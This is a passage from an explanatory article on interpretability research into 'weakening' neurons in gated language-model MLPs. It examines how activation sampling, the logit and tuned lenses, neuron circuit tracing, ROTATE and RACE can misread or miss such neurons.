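Showing weaker activations as well solves only part of the problem. Transformer Debugger, an existing tool that Gerstner and Schütze describe, samples texts from several ranges of activation, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. In a gated model, a single range can still mix opposite effects. For example, a gate value of 2 and an input value of 0.9 give an activation of about 1.59, and so do a gate value of −1 and an input value of −5.9. The tool would show both texts in the same range, even though a weakening neuron shrinks the signal it reads in the first case and enlarges it in the second.

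A description based on texts can also be accurate but miss what a neuron contributes to a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose contribution to addition problems depends strongly on whether the sum ends in 7. Its automatically generated description mentions years that end in 7, in texts about US presidents or historical timelines. The paper's automatic descriptions treat positive and negative activations separately, but this still merges the four combinations of gate and input signs into two.

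Another approach lists the tokens whose logits a neuron's output weights raise the most. The list doesn't show whether the stream already favours those tokens. Suppose two neurons both have a gate value of 3 and an output weight of 0.1 in the direction for "review", but one has an input weight of 1 in that direction and the other has −1.

| "Review" signal before | After the strengthening neuron (input weight 1) | After the weakening neuron (input weight −1) |
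|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.57 | 1.43 |
| −2 | −2.57 | −1.43 |

The two neurons have identical output tokens, but they move the signal in opposite directions in both rows.

Judged by their output tokens alone, two neurons in OLMo-7B both seem to just predict a word. Neuron 4737 in layer 28 promotes "review" when the residual stream already favours it, for example after the description of an e-book, where a review often follows. The "these" neuron in layer 29 promotes its token when the stream disfavours it. Gerstner and Schütze found weakening neurons harder to interpret than strengthening ones, because what they promote seems to conflict with what the stream already predicts. A list of output tokens does not show that conflict, so it can make a weakening neuron look simpler than it is.

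### Reading middle layers as draft predictions

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after a middle layer. Researchers often treat the resulting probabilities as a draft of the model's prediction, but the stream at that point may contain signals that later layers will remove.

GELU-4L provides a likely example, although Janiak and colleagues did not apply the lens to it. The push towards "bottom" is still fully present in the stream after the second layer, but most of it has gone after the third layer's attention part. The same push is there for unrelated text, so it was never a prediction about this sentence. Someone comparing the lens's outputs at these two points might still conclude that the model first favoured "bottom" and then changed its prediction.

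A later method, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that brings its draft as close as possible to the final prediction. The correction can account for a signal that later layers always remove. It can't fully account for a conditional weakening neuron, because the correction is a fixed linear formula and the neuron multiplies two values it reads. Suppose a signal is 2 or −2 equally often, and the neuron erases it on a random half of tokens. The best linear correction halves the signal everywhere, so the draft contains a signal of size 1 on every token, although its final size is 0 on half of them and 2 on the rest.

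### Tracing circuits through neurons

Circuit tracing is the search for a small set of components that together account for one behavior. Most recent work traces learned features instead of neurons. These features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to express the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

Arora and colleagues traced the neurons themselves. In one test, they had Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They scored every neuron's importance on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the rest to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs per pattern. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the full model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating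 those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size. In an earlier comparison with a different scoring method, circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP layers' output vectors were about 100 times larger.

The method gives each neuron a positive or negative score that includes its effects through later layers, so it avoids part of the error in direct logit attribution. But it doesn't distinguish weakening neurons from other neurons that lower the same logit, and one of its rules understates how much the weakening neurons erase. In a gated neuron, this rule splits the credit equally between what the gate weights read and what the input weights read, which keeps the total credit equal to the model's output.

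Suppose an early neuron adds 3 to a logit, and a conditional weakening neuron with a constant gate value removes 2.5 of it. Only half of the −2.5 counts toward the early neuron's score, which is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75, but ablating the early neuron would lower the logit by only 0.5. The other half counts toward the score of whatever opened the gate. Individual scores could therefore be misleading, but this doesn't undermine the result for 200 neurons, because the final tests ran on the unmodified model.

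Arora and colleagues also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For these questions, their published rule keeps a neuron in the circuit only if it raises the combined logit of the model's top five predictions by at least 0.5% of its value. The rule therefore excludes any neuron that lowers the combined logit overall, however large its effect.

They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these neurons were always active and didn't seem to carry information about the task. This is reasonable when looking for the steps of one answer, but frequently active neurons in OLMo-7B tend to have opposed weights, so the excluded neurons might include weakening neurons that affect every answer. The paper lists all 12 and the model's weights are public, so computing their input-output cosines would show whether any of them are weakening neurons.

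### Splitting a neuron's weights into concepts

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions, each associated with a small set of tokens. ROTATE starts from the weight vector and searches for a nearby direction that affects a few tokens much more than the rest. It then masks those tokens and searches again, 50 times in total. Like the input-output cosine, the calculation needs only the model's weights.

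Avrahamy and colleagues tested each direction by having a language model describe it and then write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the texts that fit. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 71% of the ROTATE directions passed on average, compared with 49% for the better of two sets of SAE descriptions. In the other three layers they tested, one from the same model and two from Gemma-2-2B, 46% to 58% passed for ROTATE and 34% to 46% for the SAE.

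These experiments don't distinguish weakening neurons from other neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues split the gate weights and the output weights but not the input weights, so they never compare a neuron's input and output weights, which determine whether it weakens what it reads. They chose the gate weights because the gate's activation is "mostly positive". That claim is hard to reconcile with Dam and Gopalakrishnan's measurements, in which most gate values were zero or negative in all ten gated models.

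ROTATE works equally well on input weights, according to the paper, so it could reveal weakening that the input-output cosine misses. Suppose a neuron reads the directions for "cat" and "dog" equally, with input weights (1, 1), and its output weights are (−0.1, 0.1). The cosine is zero. But when the gate value is positive, the neuron shrinks the "cat" signal if only "cat" is present and enlarges the "dog" signal if only "dog" is present. Splitting both weight vectors by concept and comparing the matching parts would show both effects.

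### Scoring agreement with the rest of the layer

*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for ranking neurons by how consistently they contribute on one kind of text, such as computer code or mathematics. For each token, a neuron's score measures how closely the vector it adds is aligned with the layer's update, which is the sum of the vectors that all the layer's neurons add. The score is positive if the neuron's vector points with the update and negative if it points against it. The method then averages each neuron's scores over many tokens and lowers the rank of neurons whose average is uncertain.

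The method needs only ordinary runs of the model, and Wang and colleagues report that scoring takes about a hundredth of the computation of gradient-based methods. They applied it to models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

A neuron that weakens a signal can have a positive or negative RACE score, because the sign shows whether the neuron's contribution goes in the same direction as the layer's overall update. Suppose a neuron reduces a signal by 0.3. It scores +0.3 if the layer's update consists of shrinking that signal, and −0.3 if the layer as a whole enlarges it.

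The default ranking also drops every neuron with a negative average score. A weakening neuron that usually opposes the rest of its layer would be missing from the results, even if removing it changed the model's predictions. An optional filter excludes neurons that also rank highly on a reference set of other text, so it could remove weakening neurons that are active on nearly all text. Both steps suit the paper's aim of finding neurons specific to one domain, but a low RACE rank isn't evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

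### Neurons or learned features

A more basic objection is that individual neurons are the wrong things to classify, because each one contributes to several features, according to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A LessWrong post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, reports that most MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B mix several concepts and that inspecting their activations usually reveals little. If so, a neuron with a cosine of −0.6 may shrink some concepts and strengthen others, as in the "cat" and "dog" example. Following a learned feature for Chicago would then be a better way to find out whether a model erases "Chicago".

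Arora and colleagues give the best reply so far, because their circuits of neurons were as small and as accurate as circuits of SAE features. An SAE also reproduces the model's activations imperfectly, and what it leaves out may matter. It can split one concept across several features or absorb one concept into another's feature. Arora and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which simpler methods often did better than SAEs.

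Some individual neurons also had a clear role. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23 made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital.

But a small circuit can still be hard for people to understand. The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The LessWrong post also supports a position between the two sides. It reports a small set of neurons with a disproportionate effect on next-token predictions, whose activations tended to have sharper peaks than average. The post describes these results as highly experimental. If they hold up, a few neurons are good units of analysis and most aren't, but we don't know which group most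 weakening neurons belong to.

ROTATE's better scores are weaker evidence in favor of neurons than they seem. The SAEs in that comparison were trained on the residual stream, and the researchers adapted them to split neuron weights, the task ROTATE was designed for. ROTATE also assumes that a neuron can mix several concepts.

For weakening neurons, the objection applies mainly to claims about what a neuron erases, not to the geometric claim that it shrinks the direction it reads. The model also applies Swish to each neuron's gate value separately, so whether a signal shrinks or grows depends on individual neurons.

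Transcoder units are a closer substitute for neurons in this analysis than features of the residual stream, which won't work because they have no gate and no pair of input and output weights. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a whole MLP layer using more units, few of which are active at once. Each unit has an input vector and an output vector, so researchers could compute the same cosine. If many units had strongly opposed vectors, weakening would be part of what the layer computes. If almost none did, the opposed weights of neurons might just be a side effect of packing several concepts into each neuron.

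### Models that remain unexamined

In all 12 models in Gerstner and Schütze's preprint, every token passes through every neuron. No published count of weakening neurons seems to include a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the neurons.

The cosines would be no harder to compute for such a model, but they would be harder to interpret, because a weakening neuron could act only on tokens that the model sends through its MLP. Direct logit attribution might then estimate an earlier head's effect accurately on most tokens but be badly wrong on the few that pass through that MLP. An average over a whole text could easily hide the error.

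Only the companies that built the largest closed models can inspect their weights, and outside researchers can't calculate an input-output cosine from the models' answers. But they can test open models larger than those in the preprint. Wang and colleagues already ran RACE on the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1, and counting that model's weakening neurons would take far less computation than running the model on text.
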